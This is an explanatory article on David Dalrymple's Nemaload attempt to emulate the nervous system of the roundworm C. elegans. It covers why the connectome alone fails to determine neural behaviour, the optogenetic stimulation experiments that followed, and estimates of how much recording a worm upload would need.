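# David Dalrymple's Nemaload project and why worm emulation stalled

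## The worm, its wiring diagram and the start of Nemaload

Nemaload was an attempt to copy the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, or *C. elegans*, into software. David Dalrymple, an American computer scientist who had recently turned to neuroscience, began the project in 2011 and gave it up unfinished. The worm is transparent, about a millimetre long, and has 302 neurons. Dalrymple planned to stimulate those neurons with light in living worms, record how the rest of the nervous system responded, and build a simulation from the recordings.

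Researchers call such a copy an emulation or, informally, an upload. It has to reproduce how one particular nervous system behaves, including whatever that animal has learned. The blogger Jeff Kaufman proposed a test in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014), and a later survey of the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021), repeats it. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus one way and another group to respond the opposite way, scan both groups, and check whether the simulated worms respond as their originals did. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* adds that the copy's behavior should not drift further from a real worm's the longer it runs.

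### The worm and its connectome

Émile Maupas first described the species in 1900, from worms found in Algerian soil. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed it as a model organism in 1963 at the MRC Laboratory in Cambridge, England, according to OpenWorm, a volunteer group that has been building a simulated worm since 2011. Brenner wanted an animal in which he could follow the path from genes to body to behaviour. The worm breeds quickly, is transparent, and has exactly 959 body cells as an adult. Biologists have named every one of its neurons.

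Brenner's colleague John White led the effort to trace how those neurons connect. Portside's *Is This Virtual Worm the First Sign of the Singularity?*, a reprint of a 2013 Atlantic article, describes how Nichol Thomson cut worms into some 20,000 very thin slices and imaged them with an electron microscope. Eileen Southgate, a technician, then labelled each nerve cell and connection in the pictures. The work took thirteen years, and White's team published it in 1986. Neuroscientists now call such a map a connectome, and in 2013 the worm was still the only animal with a complete one.

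The map is a composite of five worms, and counts of its connections vary from about 5,000 in Scientific American to about 10,000 in the Atlantic article. Dalrymple put the number at fewer than 8,000 synapses. More important for an emulator, the slices came from dead animals, so they show which neurons connect but not how strongly one acts on another.

### Why start with a worm

Most people who care about emulation eventually want to emulate the human brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap towards this in 2008. According to Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), they estimated that simulating a brain at the level of electrical activity would take about 10^22 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2011 managed nearly 10^16, about a millionth of that. Nobody had a wiring diagram of the human brain's roughly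 hundred billion neurons either. The failure to emulate a person in 2011 was therefore no evidence about whether emulation could work.

A failure to emulate a worm was more troubling, because its wiring had been public for 25 years and ordinary computers could handle 302 neurons. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, expected his simulation to run in real time on a laptop. In *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (davidad, 2012), he estimated that graphics and body physics would take more than five times as much computation as the worm's "mind". Another reason to start small is that light microscopy reaches only about 750 microns into living tissue with current techniques, so recording a whole brain this way requires a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fly.

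Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in emulation, doubted that the worm was the easy case. He told Kaufman that data on the physiology of worm neurons were very scarce. Researchers did not even know the sign of many synapses, meaning whether they excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. Hayworth thought a well-studied piece of mammalian brain such as the retina might be easier, despite its size. Stephen Larson, who was coordinating OpenWorm, disagreed. The retina had no connectome at the time, specialists still argued about its cell types, and breeding a specific mutant mouse took months, whereas a worm biologist could alter gene activity through the animals' food. Larson made the stronger case about which animal to experiment on, but Hayworth was right about the missing data. Larson did not really deny that the data were missing; he thought modellers could fill the gaps with provisional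 values and correct them later.

It is also unclear how much a successful worm upload would prove about people. Dalrymple expected sceptics to adjust their arguments and object that worm neurons lack the sharp electrical spikes of mammalian ones, or that he had left out learning and development. He claimed only that a working upload would supply hard data, from which he thought one could extrapolate an upper bound for humans to within an order of magnitude or two.

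The worm remains the first candidate for emulation. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue for reverse engineering the nervous system of *C. elegans* in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as the practical test bed before larval zebrafish, mice and eventually humans.

### Kaufman's search for an uploaded worm

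In October 2011 Kaufman looked for existing emulations of the worm. He posted the results on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in artificial intelligence, and published a revised version on his blog a few days later. The LessWrong post, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011), lists sixteen researchers at seven institutions. Most had modelled some part of the worm, such as its sense of touch or how it steers towards chemicals. Kaufman found only three projects that had tried to model the whole worm.

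NemaSys, at the University of Oregon in the late 1990s, was planned as a model of the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and a full set of senses. The group published papers on parts of the model but never finished it. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Tokyo released an initial report in 1998, and Kaufman could find nothing after it. The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University, around 2004, got further and produced a simulated worm that backed away when the researchers poked it on the head.

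A neuron may excite or inhibit another, strongly or weakly. Modellers often represent this effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which is positive for excitation, negative for inhibition and further from zero for a stronger effect. The Hiroshima researchers had a map of the neurons but did not know the weights. They used a machine-learning algorithm to search for weights that made the simulated worm retreat from a poke as a real one would, rather than measuring them in a worm. Kaufman described this step as "kind of cheating".

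The complaint is fair, but the result does show that a network built on the worm's wiring can produce a retreat, given suitable weights. It gives no reason to think that a real worm has those weights, because the algorithm would have accepted any set that produced the behaviour. A model fitted to one reflex may therefore get others wrong, and the Hiroshima model did little besides respond to pokes.

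Researchers still have the same worry about simulated animals. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues ask whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. They write that virtual animals can be powerful complements to experiments, but only if their components and the interfaces between them are grounded in biology. The worm itself has not been fully simulated either. According to *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025), a 2024 model from Beijing covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and can zigzag forward, but does not learn.

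Kaufman ended up more pessimistic than he had started. He guessed that a worm simulation was about ten years off, for a total of 25 years of work, and that the worm represented perhaps a hundredth of the discovery needed to emulate a human. That gives 2,500 years for a human emulation, or 250 if early successes drew in ten times the effort. One reader objected that the method was absurdly sensitive. If Kaufman had done his survey ten years later and found an uploaded worm, his estimate for humans would have changed by centuries. Kaufman conceded "very wide error bars", and his survey of the projects is much more reliable than this estimate.

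### Reading and writing with light

The Hiroshima group needed a way to measure the weights in a live animal. For decades the main method was patch clamping, in which a researcher painstakingly places an electrode on each neuron. It is very accurate but feasible for only about three neurons at once, and the worm has 302. By 2011, two optical techniques offered an alternative to electrodes.

Optogenetics lets researchers control neurons with light. They insert a gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen cells, and light of the right colour then activates or silences those cells, depending on the protein. At Harvard, Andrew Leifer and his colleagues had already used the technique on freely swimming worms, with software that tracked each worm and aimed laser light at selected cells. Leifer told Scientific American that he hoped one day to model the entire nervous system, which would be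 a rudimentary form of "uploading a mind".

Calcium imaging lets researchers watch neurons' activity. Calcium ions flow into a neuron when it becomes active, so researchers engineer the animal to make a protein whose glow changes with the calcium level, and a camera records the changes in brightness. This measures activity indirectly, because the protein responds to calcium rather than to the cell's voltage. The method's main advantage is that one camera can record many neurons at once.

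### From a comment to a thesis plan

Dalrymple's project entered public discussion in the comments under Kaufman's LessWrong post. A reader mentioned that someone named Dalrymple was trying to emulate all of *C. elegans*. Dalrymple replied, "That's me," and explained why he was attempting something many others had failed to do.

Dalrymple considered the connectome not very helpful for emulation. He wrote that the project needed to perturb single neurons thousands of times and record how the network responded. A statistical model would quickly process each result and select the next neuron to perturb. Optogenetics had just made this reasonable to attempt. The worm was a good subject because it is transparent, easy to modify genetically, and nearly identical from one individual to the next. However, its body acts as a cylindrical lens, which bends the light going in and out, and its nervous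 system has little symmetry to exploit. Dalrymple thought clever optics and computing would solve these problems, and he expected to finish in two or three years.

On 30 November 2011 he made the case to a less sympathetic audience, in a guest lecture for Marvin Minsky's MIT course The Society of Mind. Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, professed disdain for neuroscience. Dalrymple, who had been his teaching assistant, wanted to give him and his students a fairer picture of where the field was going. He called the lecture "Mind vs. Brain: Confessions of a Defector", spoke for about 22 minutes and then took questions for more than an hour. According to someone who watched the recording, he listed stereotyped behaviours that a simulated worm ought to reproduce, such as turning round in response to a given stimulus. The course page, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mind vs. Brain*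 (2011), names only Minsky as instructor, so searching there for Dalrymple's name would not find it.

He posted the recording to LessWrong on 13 April 2012, with a short note on his plans. He was still completing course requirements and laboratory training in Harvard's biophysics PhD programme and intending to upload a worm for his thesis.

Despite that note, later accounts disagree about where he was studying. Kaufman's blog describes him as working "at MIT" in November 2011, Asterisk places Nemaload there too, and the Atlantic article calls him an MIT graduate student in 2013. Brain Preservation Foundation's *David Dalrymple* lists both universities. Dalrymple's own CV resolves most of the disagreement. He took a master's degree at MIT and worked there towards a doctorate in artificial intelligence from 2008 to 2010. He turned to neuroscience in the summer of 2010, then spent a year as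 an independent scientist, writing software to extract the signals of individual cells from video of glowing bacteria. From 2011 to 2012 he was a doctoral student at Harvard, but he left without the degree. In 2012 and 2013 he was a research affiliate at MIT while living in San Francisco, and coordinated work on the worm in laboratories at MIT, the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of Vienna.

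So Dalrymple started Nemaload as a Harvard student and continued it under an MIT affiliation, and the Atlantic's description of him as a "graduate student" was out of date when it was published. He did have a link with MIT throughout, however. The commenter who first mentioned him on LessWrong in 2011 gave the address of a profile on the website of Ed Boyden's MIT laboratory, the Synthetic Neurobiology Group. The laboratory's page about him, *David Dalrymple*, still describes the worm project.

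### Nemaload and OpenWorm

OpenWorm, which started in the same year as Nemaload and worked on the same animal, grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. Its volunteers, who have no central laboratory, write open-source software that combines published data on the worm's cells, wiring and muscles with a simulated body in a simulated dish. Most of those data are anatomical and come from dead worms. Where nobody has measured a quantity, OpenWorm's *Project Background* explains, the modellers generate many versions of the model with slightly different values and keep adjusting in whatever direction improves the results. This resembles the Hiroshima method, but Larson defended it on the grounds that a working framework exposes gaps in the data and gives experimenters a reason to fill them. Dalrymple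 wanted to fill the gaps first. He contributed to OpenWorm, but he told the Atlantic that an accurate model required a great deal of functional data, meaning measurements of what neurons do in a living animal, which nobody had yet collected. He was building an automated apparatus to collect them, and hoped that the two projects would eventually "meet in the middle". The connectome software that OpenWorm now maintains accepts functional as well as anatomical datasets.

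## Why the wiring diagram was not enough

Dalrymple thought a connectome lacked information that a circuit schematic has, though people often think of the two as equivalent. This was his main reason for wanting to stimulate living worms. In a 2011 comment on LessWrong, he compared the connectome to a schematic from which someone has erased every component symbol. The lines still show what connects to what, but the circuit's behaviour depends on where the resistors and transistors are. "Good luck trying to reproduce the original functionality from that data," he wrote.

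### The same wires, different behaviour

A network of three neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that neuron A connects to B and to C, and that C also connects to B. In a simple linear model, a neuron's activity is any input from outside plus the activity of each neuron that connects to it, multiplied by the synaptic weight of that connection. Write x for the list of activities, u for the outside inputs and W for the table of weights. At steady state

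x = Wx + u, and therefore x = (I − W)⁻¹u,

where I is the identity matrix. Let every weight have size 1, let A excite both its partners, and give A one unit of input. A settles at 1 and so does C. B gets 1 from A, plus whatever C contributes. If C excites B, then B settles at 2. If C inhibits B, the two contributions cancel and B settles at 0. An electron microscopist who traced the connections would draw the same diagram in both cases.

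The strength of a connection matters too. If C inhibits B with a weight of one half, B settles at 0.5. Stimulating A and recording B distinguishes these cases. Stimulating all three neurons in turn gives the whole matrix (I − W)⁻¹, one column at a time, and inverting it gives I − W, and so W. In a linear network without noise, perturbation recovers both the weights and the wiring. Real neurons are noisy and nonlinear, so the inference is much harder in a worm.

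The wiring diagram is missing more than the signs and strengths of connections. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, Kaufman used a model in which a neuron fires once the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so a modeller needs the thresholds as well as the weights. Nobody had found a way to read either from a real worm. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a review mostly about the fruit fly, add that a wiring diagram does not determine how excitable a cell's membrane is, and that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into a weight.

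Neurons also communicate by extrasynaptic signalling, in which chemicals diffuse through the surrounding fluid instead of passing through the mapped connections. Some of these chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how other neurons behave. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes an example from crabs and lobsters, in which about 30 neurons control two stomach rhythms. Eve Marder of Brandeis University and others found that when certain neuromodulators are present, a neuron can switch from one rhythm to the other without any change in its wiring.

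Learning makes a particular worm even harder to copy, because even a perfect set of average weights would leave out what that worm had learned. Real worms can learn to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek out that temperature. They do this without growing new neurons or connections, so Kaufman concluded that they must be changing their weights. (Changes in the cells themselves or in extrasynaptic signals could also contribute.) Existing simulations kept their weights fixed, so they could not learn. Kaufman wrote his 2014 post in response to news stories that OpenWorm had uploaded a worm into a robot. As far as he could tell, the robot's builder had set every weight to +1 or −1.

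### Could a better microscope fill the gaps?

One reply to Dalrymple is that the missing values might be visible in the tissue if researchers knew what to look for. In 2011, Kaufman asked Hayworth whether even a nanometre-scale scan of a whole brain would fall short without a way to see whether a synapse was excitatory or inhibitory. Hayworth agreed that it would, but said that researchers already knew the visual clues for some systems, including the retina, and would learn more once they routinely combined large-scale electron microscopy with recordings of activity.

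Larson answered that biologists could already identify the signs in the worm with methods related to the fluorescent proteins they use to label cells. The obstacle was that government funders had very little interest in paying for the work. He called the signs "known unknowns" and thought the worm had fewer unknown unknowns than any other animal because biologists had studied it so thoroughly.

A reader took Dalrymple to mean that a complete scan at five-nanometre resolution could not capture a person. Dalrymple replied that such a scan holds far more information than a connectome, especially with good stains, but that most people who make the scans extract only the connectome. He conceded that some feature of a cell's shape, or some future stain, might predict the important parameters very well. But he objected that nobody knew what those parameters were, even in the worm, so nobody could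 be confident that a scan would capture them.

Hayworth's optimism has held up fairly well for signs. Biologists can now estimate many of them from the genes that neurons express, and Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026), in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, used recent data on signs to look for recurring patterns of excitation and inhibition across the connectome. But the estimates can be wrong. A modeller who considered only the transmitter glutamate would conclude that the neuron AFD inhibits its partner AIY, because the molecular machinery for that is present, but AFD excites AIY because it also releases peptides.

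### Stimulating the worm's head, one neuron at a time

Researchers could not test Dalrymple's argument until they could identify individual neurons in recordings. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini published a colour-coding system that made this possible, and found no correlation between the worm's wiring and its recorded activity. The finding divided researchers, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Manuel Zimmer's group in Vienna then measured how strongly the spontaneous activity of each pair of neurons was correlated. The Simons Foundation (2022) reported that chemical synapses were not particularly good indicators of these correlations.

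Correlations are weak evidence because they cover only neurons that happen to be active, and two neurons can be active together when a third drives both. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues came much closer to what Dalrymple had proposed. Working in Leifer's laboratory, by then at Princeton, they engineered worms suited to both optogenetics and calcium imaging. They held each worm still while it was awake and aimed a pulse of light lasting up to half a second at one neuron while recording the others. Every 30 seconds they moved to another neuron, mostly at random, for up to 40 minutes. That allows about 80 stimulations per worm, or some 9,000 across the 113 worms they used.

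The resulting atlas covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. For each pair, it gives the average response of one neuron when the researchers stimulated the other. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and 11% of those responses were inhibitory. Both percentages are probably too low, because many pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the separate test for its absence, and a camera can detect inhibition only in a neuron that was already active.

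Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons further apart on the map. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs passed the test for having no functional connection. One possible reason is inhibition, as in the three-neuron example, where stimulating A leaves B at 0 when C inhibits B, even though a wire runs from A to B.

To allow for such indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the weights from synapse counts and the signs from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to have larger measured ones. But the overall fit was poor. Its R² was negative, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which means that even after the best rescaling, the predictions did worse than guessing the average response for every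 pair.

This is good evidence for Dalrymple's claim that the wiring diagram alone does not determine the behaviour, but weaker evidence about why. The simulation could have failed because of its assumptions, such as those about timing, as the researchers acknowledge. They then let the weights and signs vary to fit the measurements, but allowed no connections beyond those in the diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor, so they looked for signals that travel outside the wiring.

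### Signals outside the wires

The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few, weak outgoing connections. When the researchers stimulated it, many neurons responded, including three types (URX, ADL and AWB) that the anatomical simulation had predicted would not respond. RID has no direct connection to any of these three types, and the shortest indirect routes depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

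Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts the release of peptides and some other chemicals from neurons. The three responses to RID shrank or disappeared. The responding cells also have receptors for RID's peptides, so extrasynaptic signalling is a much more plausible explanation than a weak chain of synapses.

A search through the rest of the atlas found 53 pairs, about 4% of the connections in the atlas, that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. This is a lower bound, since the search would miss pairs that communicate both by wire and by diffusion. Some of these signals took effect in under a second, about as quickly as signals through synapses, although researchers had mostly thought of peptides as adjusting neurons' excitability over longer periods.

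The atlas also predicted spontaneous neural activity better than the connectome did. The researchers recorded a separate set of immobilised worms without stimulating them and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. Raw synapse counts did badly, the anatomical simulation did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best. Predicting joint activity is a long way from predicting a worm's behaviour, but responses measured in stimulated worms did carry over to different worms that had received no stimulation.

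The experiment has limits that matter for emulation. The engineered worms were sluggish, crawling at about 0.02 mm per second against 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their nervous systems may not be quite normal. Responses varied between trials and animals, sometimes even in sign. The atlas records the total effect of one neuron on another over all routes, which corresponds to (I − W)⁻¹ in the linear example, rather than W. Randi and colleagues considered inferring the direct connections from these totals, but thought this might need cleaner data than they had.

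Leifer's group later asked whether the map and the atlas at least share the same large-scale organisation. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted the same 188 head neurons into groups with similar patterns of connection. They found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the signalling, and these mostly did not match. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system.

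The best-connected neurons, or hubs, also mostly differed between the two networks. The anatomical hubs may still be important. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 study, cites experiments in which silencing several hubs disrupted coordinated activity across the worm's brain.

### What the connectome is good for

So far the evidence favours Dalrymple's claim that the connectome is insufficient for an emulation. He also claimed that it is "not actually very helpful", but later work by the same Princeton laboratory suggests otherwise.

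In 2024, Matthew Creamer, Leifer and their colleagues posted *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, which describes a linear model much like the three-neuron example, with noise and changes over time added. A weight can differ from zero only where the connectome has a synapse. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings from the 2023 stimulation experiments rather than trying to derive them from anatomy. They then simulated stimulating each neuron and compared the results with recordings from worms left out of the fitting.

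The model matched the measured responses 92% as well as a second set of real recordings would have. Even real recordings match each other imperfectly, because the measurements are noisy and worms differ, so the figure does not mean that the model predicted 92% of what the neurons did. The model also accounted for responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through chains of connected neurons.

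The most informative part of the study is a control in which the researchers scrambled the connectome, keeping the number of connections but putting them in the wrong places, and fitted the model again. The scrambled model did much worse. Adding connections not on the real map brought no improvement. The weights that worked best did not follow the synapse counts, which fits Dalrymple's argument and may help explain why the 2023 simulation did so badly.

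A control that scrambles the wiring is worth more than a lifelike simulation. Brunton and colleagues gave their simulated worm brain control of a fly's body by training a separate artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, but they argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's, since the artificial network did all the learning. In the Princeton model, by contrast, scrambling the real wiring ruined the predictions.

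The result's implications for extrasynaptic signalling are less clear. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", and the finding that extra connections did not help supports him. But a model with thousands of adjustable weights might reproduce a peptide signal by sending it through a chain of synapses that the worm does not use for that purpose. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved in the work, noted that the source of the causality is hidden inside the model. He suggested testing the model on a well-understood part of the nervous system, such as the senses. Creamer said that wireless signals may be very important for individual connections, and that variation between animals could hide some of them. The RID experiment is still better evidence about that neuron than the model is.

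Other groups have also found that models work best when they combine wiring with recordings. In *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity* (2022), Mi, Xu and colleagues fitted a simulation of the worm to calcium recordings. It predicted the activity of withheld neurons significantly better when it included the connectome. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) takes its wiring from the connectome and its physiological values from recordings, and reproduces the worm's seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement. It covers only the neurons that command movement and those feeding into them.

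*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes models that combine the fruit fly's wiring with training to detect motion. A model with the full wiring but random values for its cells and synapses could still predict whether neurons prefer light or dark, but it was poor at predicting which direction of motion they respond to. A model trained with only the coarse wiring between cell types also predicted poorly. The wiring therefore carried information about function, and more of it at finer resolution, but it was not enough on its own to predict the neurons' preferred directions well.

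In the 1980s Martin Chalfie used the connectome to predict which neurons make a worm back away from a touch on the head or move forward from a touch on the tail, then confirmed the prediction by destroying those neurons with a laser. The neuroscientist Anthony Movshon granted that the map had been a basis for many elegant experiments, but told a debate at Columbia University that "that connectome by itself has not explained anything". Chalfie's result does not really contradict him, because the map helped Chalfie identify which neurons to test, but he still needed the laser experiment. Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown, and used updated maps to suggest some.

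Without the wiring diagram, a linear emulation of the 188 neurons in the worm's head has to estimate 35,156 weights, one for each ordered pair. Dvali and colleagues count 3,250 pairs with a wired connection, so a modeller who trusts the diagram can set about nine-tenths of the weights to zero and needs far less data to estimate the rest. This matters because actual recordings are noisy, and Randi and colleagues measured some pairs only once. With unlimited clean recordings, the diagram would hardly help, because the responses would reveal the wiring anyway.

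I would therefore call Dalrymple right about insufficiency and too dismissive of the map.

Dalrymple's practical conclusion still holds, because the successful worm models all needed recordings from living animals, and the Princeton model needed the kind of stimulation data he had set out to collect.

But none of these models is an upload in Kaufman's sense. Worms can learn within a trial lasting minutes. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that functional maps averaged over trials therefore cannot explain how behaviour changes from minute to minute. To copy a trained worm, researchers would have to estimate the weights from that animal, but Randi and colleagues had to pool data from 113 worms to cover two-thirds of the pairs of neurons in the head.

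## How the uploading machine was meant to work, and what was built

Dalrymple wanted to automate the loop of stimulating a neuron, recording the response and using a statistical model to choose the next target. Between recording and modelling, the machine also had to identify each cell. *Mind Uploading in C. Elegans*, a set of slides by team member Petr Baudiš, divides the work into genetic engineering, imaging, perturbation and modelling, with feedback between the stages.

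### Aiming at one neuron

The best existing system for stimulating neurons was one that Leifer and his colleagues at Harvard had described in 2011. It used an array of tiny mirrors to aim laser light at a crawling worm, updating the target about 50 times a second, with a resolution of about 30 micrometres. A worm neuron's cell body is only a few micrometres across, and about 200 of them are packed into the head, so a spot that size covers many cells. To avoid stimulating them all, the Harvard group made only certain types of cell light-sensitive. That works for studying one circuit, but Dalrymple needed to be able to target any neuron in the same worm.

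According to Baudiš's slides, the planned solution was two-photon digital holography. In ordinary optogenetics, a single photon can activate a light-sensitive protein, so a beam affects cells all along its path. In the two-photon method, the protein has to absorb two lower-energy photons at almost the same time. This rarely happens except at the focus, where the light is most concentrated, so the beam doesn't activate the cells above and below the target. Holography shapes the beam so that it focuses at chosen points in three dimensions.

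This step now works. Randi and colleagues used two-photon light to stimulate single neurons for their 2023 atlas, although they had to hold the worms still. Haspel and colleagues suggest a cheaper method. They would engineer worms so that each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive. Most worms would then have one, two or three such neurons, and the experimenter could illuminate the whole animal instead of aiming at one cell. This would suit Dalrymple's plan less well, because chance would determine which neurons are light-sensitive in each worm, and the model could select only from those few.

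### Filming the others

The worm's neurons are spread through its body, and their activity changes quickly. The standard confocal microscope scans point by point, which is too slow to record this activity, so Nemaload tried two alternatives. A light-field microscope uses an array of tiny lenses to record the direction of the incoming light as well as its position, which lets a computer reconstruct a whole volume from one exposure. A light-sheet microscope illuminates one thin slice at a time with a sheet of laser light and builds up the volume from the slices.

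In 2014 a team led by Alipasha Vaziri in Vienna and Ed Boyden at MIT used the light-field method to record a whole worm. Dalrymple had been coordinating work in both cities. *Simultaneous whole-animal 3D imaging of neuronal activity using light-field microscopy* (2014) reports a volume of about 700 by 700 by 200 micrometres, imaged 20 times a second. Akst (2014), in *Neurons in Action*, gives a top speed of 50 images a second. But reconstructing a single frame could take 20 to 90 minutes of computing, so a couple of minutes of recording took weeks to process. That was too slow for the uploading machine, which had to see each result before choosing its next target.

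Light-sheet microscopes have since become much faster. One design, SCAPE, scans a slanted sheet of light through a single lens assembly. Haspel and colleagues think a version of it could image ten immobilised worms side by side about 10 times a second, the slowest rate they consider adequate, though they would prefer 100. The proteins used to detect calcium have also improved. According to Asterisk, a team at the Janelia Research Campus developed GCaMP6, a brighter and more sensitive family of these proteins, between 2013 and 2015.

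The software then has to follow each cell from frame to frame and match it to one of the 302 named neurons. This is difficult because a worm bends as it moves and the neurons in its head look much alike. Nemaload had no equivalent of the colour-coding system that Yemini's team published in 2021. Even with the colours, labelling one recording by hand takes hours, and several groups have been training neural networks to do it. Haspel and colleagues would accept identifying most neurons in most worms and throwing away the rest of the data. That is reasonable when thousands of worms contribute to one model, but each unidentified neuron would leave a gap in an upload of a single worm.

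### Choosing the next pulse

The model had to guide the choice of what to measure as well as store the results. In the earlier three-neuron network, A connects to B and C, and C connects to B. Suppose the recordings so far leave two candidates, one in which C excites B and one in which C inhibits it. Stimulating B would waste a trial because B has no outgoing connections, so both candidates predict the same result. If the machine stimulates A instead, the first candidate predicts that B will settle at 2 and the second predicts 0. A good program chooses the stimulus for which the remaining candidates' predictions differ most, relative to measurement noise.

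Nemaload's programmers built a small practice problem of this kind. The team's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, called Project Nemaload, includes "a little system of Izhikevich neurons" for testing ways to infer a network from its responses. Izhikevich neurons are a simple mathematical model best known for imitating electrical spikes, but worm neurons appear not to spike, according to Baudiš's slides. Solving the practice problem would therefore have been only a first step.

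Baudiš also wrote that the team had "no clue how to account for chemical factors (hormones)". This was less of a problem for Nemaload than it would have been for a project based on anatomy, because if stimulating one neuron changes another through a chemical, the recording includes the effect even if nobody knows the mechanism. But a chemical can also change how neurons respond later, which is harder to handle because the same pulse then gives different results at different times.

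Haspel and colleagues tested the value of perturbation on about 1,000 randomly wired artificial networks. In networks of 100 neurons, longer recordings made the fitted model's predictions somewhat better, while artificial perturbations improved them far more. Perturbation helps because, without it, the activity of different neurons often rises and falls together. If two neurons that feed a third are always active at the same moment, observation alone won't show which of them drives it, but stimulating one without the other will.

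In 2012 Dalrymple, writing as davidad, estimated that a laptop could run the finished simulation, or perhaps an iPhone if he was lucky and a few servers if he was unlucky. A rough calculation supports him. Updating 8,000 synapses 1,000 times a second takes 8 million updates per second, and a laptop can perform billions of operations per second. It could still run the simulation if the model of each neuron were a hundred times more elaborate. Computing power was therefore unlikely to prevent a worm upload once someone had the right numbers to put into the simulation.

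### How long the measurements would take

Suppose, for illustration, that the machine stimulates each of the 302 neurons ten times and that each stimulation takes 30 seconds, the interval Randi and colleagues used. Those numbers would then require 90,600 seconds of recording, or about 25 hours. That is 38 sessions of 40 minutes, the longest that Randi and colleagues ran.

In a linear network this would be enough, because the response to two neurons together is the sum of the responses to each. In a real network, a neuron may have an effect only when another is also active. There are 302 × 301 / 2 = 45,451 pairs, and stimulating each pair once would take about 16 days nonstop. Stimulating every group of three once would take more than four years. A worm lives two or three weeks, and it would be ageing and learning throughout.

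Choosing experiments adaptively could shorten the work. If the model could rule out nine pairs in ten using the wiring diagram and the single-neuron results, testing the rest would take about 38 hours. That is still a long time to experiment on one worm. Most researchers now propose dividing the experiments among many worms and pooling the results.

Haspel and colleagues estimate the total from the number of parameters to be measured. Their formula for the recording time is

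T = c²KΔt₀

where K is the number of parameters needed to describe how one neuron responds to its inputs, and Δt₀ is the time needed to pin down a neuron with a single input. The factor c measures how entangled the inputs are. It is 1 when they vary independently and grows when they tend to move together, which is why random stimulation helps. The microscope records every neuron at once, so the same T covers them all.

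The paper assumes 10 seconds for Δt₀, 10,000 parameters and a pessimistic c of 3, which gives 900,000 seconds. That is 250 hours, or a little over ten days, though the paper mistakenly converts it to 250 days. Spread over 900 worms, it is less than 17 minutes each.

By the paper's own account, the value of K is close to a guess. A linear neuron with 30 inputs would need only 45 minutes of recording, one with 1,000 parameters would need 25 hours, and one with 100,000 would need more than 100 days. Even the longest of these is manageable for a laboratory, since the paper estimates that one automated microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year. The calculation makes a good case that a project of this size is feasible, but the ten-day figure is too uncertain to plan around.

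Boyden and the neuroscientist Konrad Körding, both co-authors of that paper, set out a more demanding plan in The Transmitter in October 2025. They argue that existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and hard to combine, because the wiring, gene activity and recordings came from different worms. They want researchers to stimulate and record a living worm, then preserve that same worm and map its wiring and molecules, repeating the process across many animals. One mapping method is expansion microscopy, which physically enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Haspel and colleagues would do this mapping for only a fraction of their worms. The ten-day estimate covers only live recording, so the mapping would take additional time.

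### One worm or the average worm

Pooling data from many worms makes the number of measurements feasible, but it conflicts with the aim of uploading an individual. For example, training might give a synapse a weight of +1 in worms that learned to approach a smell and −1 in worms that learned to avoid it. Fitting a model to equal numbers of both could produce a weight of 0, which describes neither group.

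Haspel and colleagues would measure how each parameter varies among real worms and draw values at random from that distribution, so that a thousand simulated worms would vary about as much as a thousand real ones. No simulated worm would need to match a particular real one. They also leave learning out of their minimum goals, because it takes longer than the minutes-long recordings they can make in large numbers. Their project could succeed completely without uploading a worm by Kaufman's standard.

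Researchers might reconcile the two aims by recording many worms and then mapping the same animals' wiring and molecules. They may then learn to predict a synapse's weight from how it looks, and could scan one trained worm after death to read off its particular weights. Haspel and colleagues hope for such a method mainly because nobody can perturb every neuron in a human brain. If it worked, it would also confirm Dalrymple's concession that some future stain might reveal the important parameters. Nobody has yet shown that a worm's memories are visible in this way.

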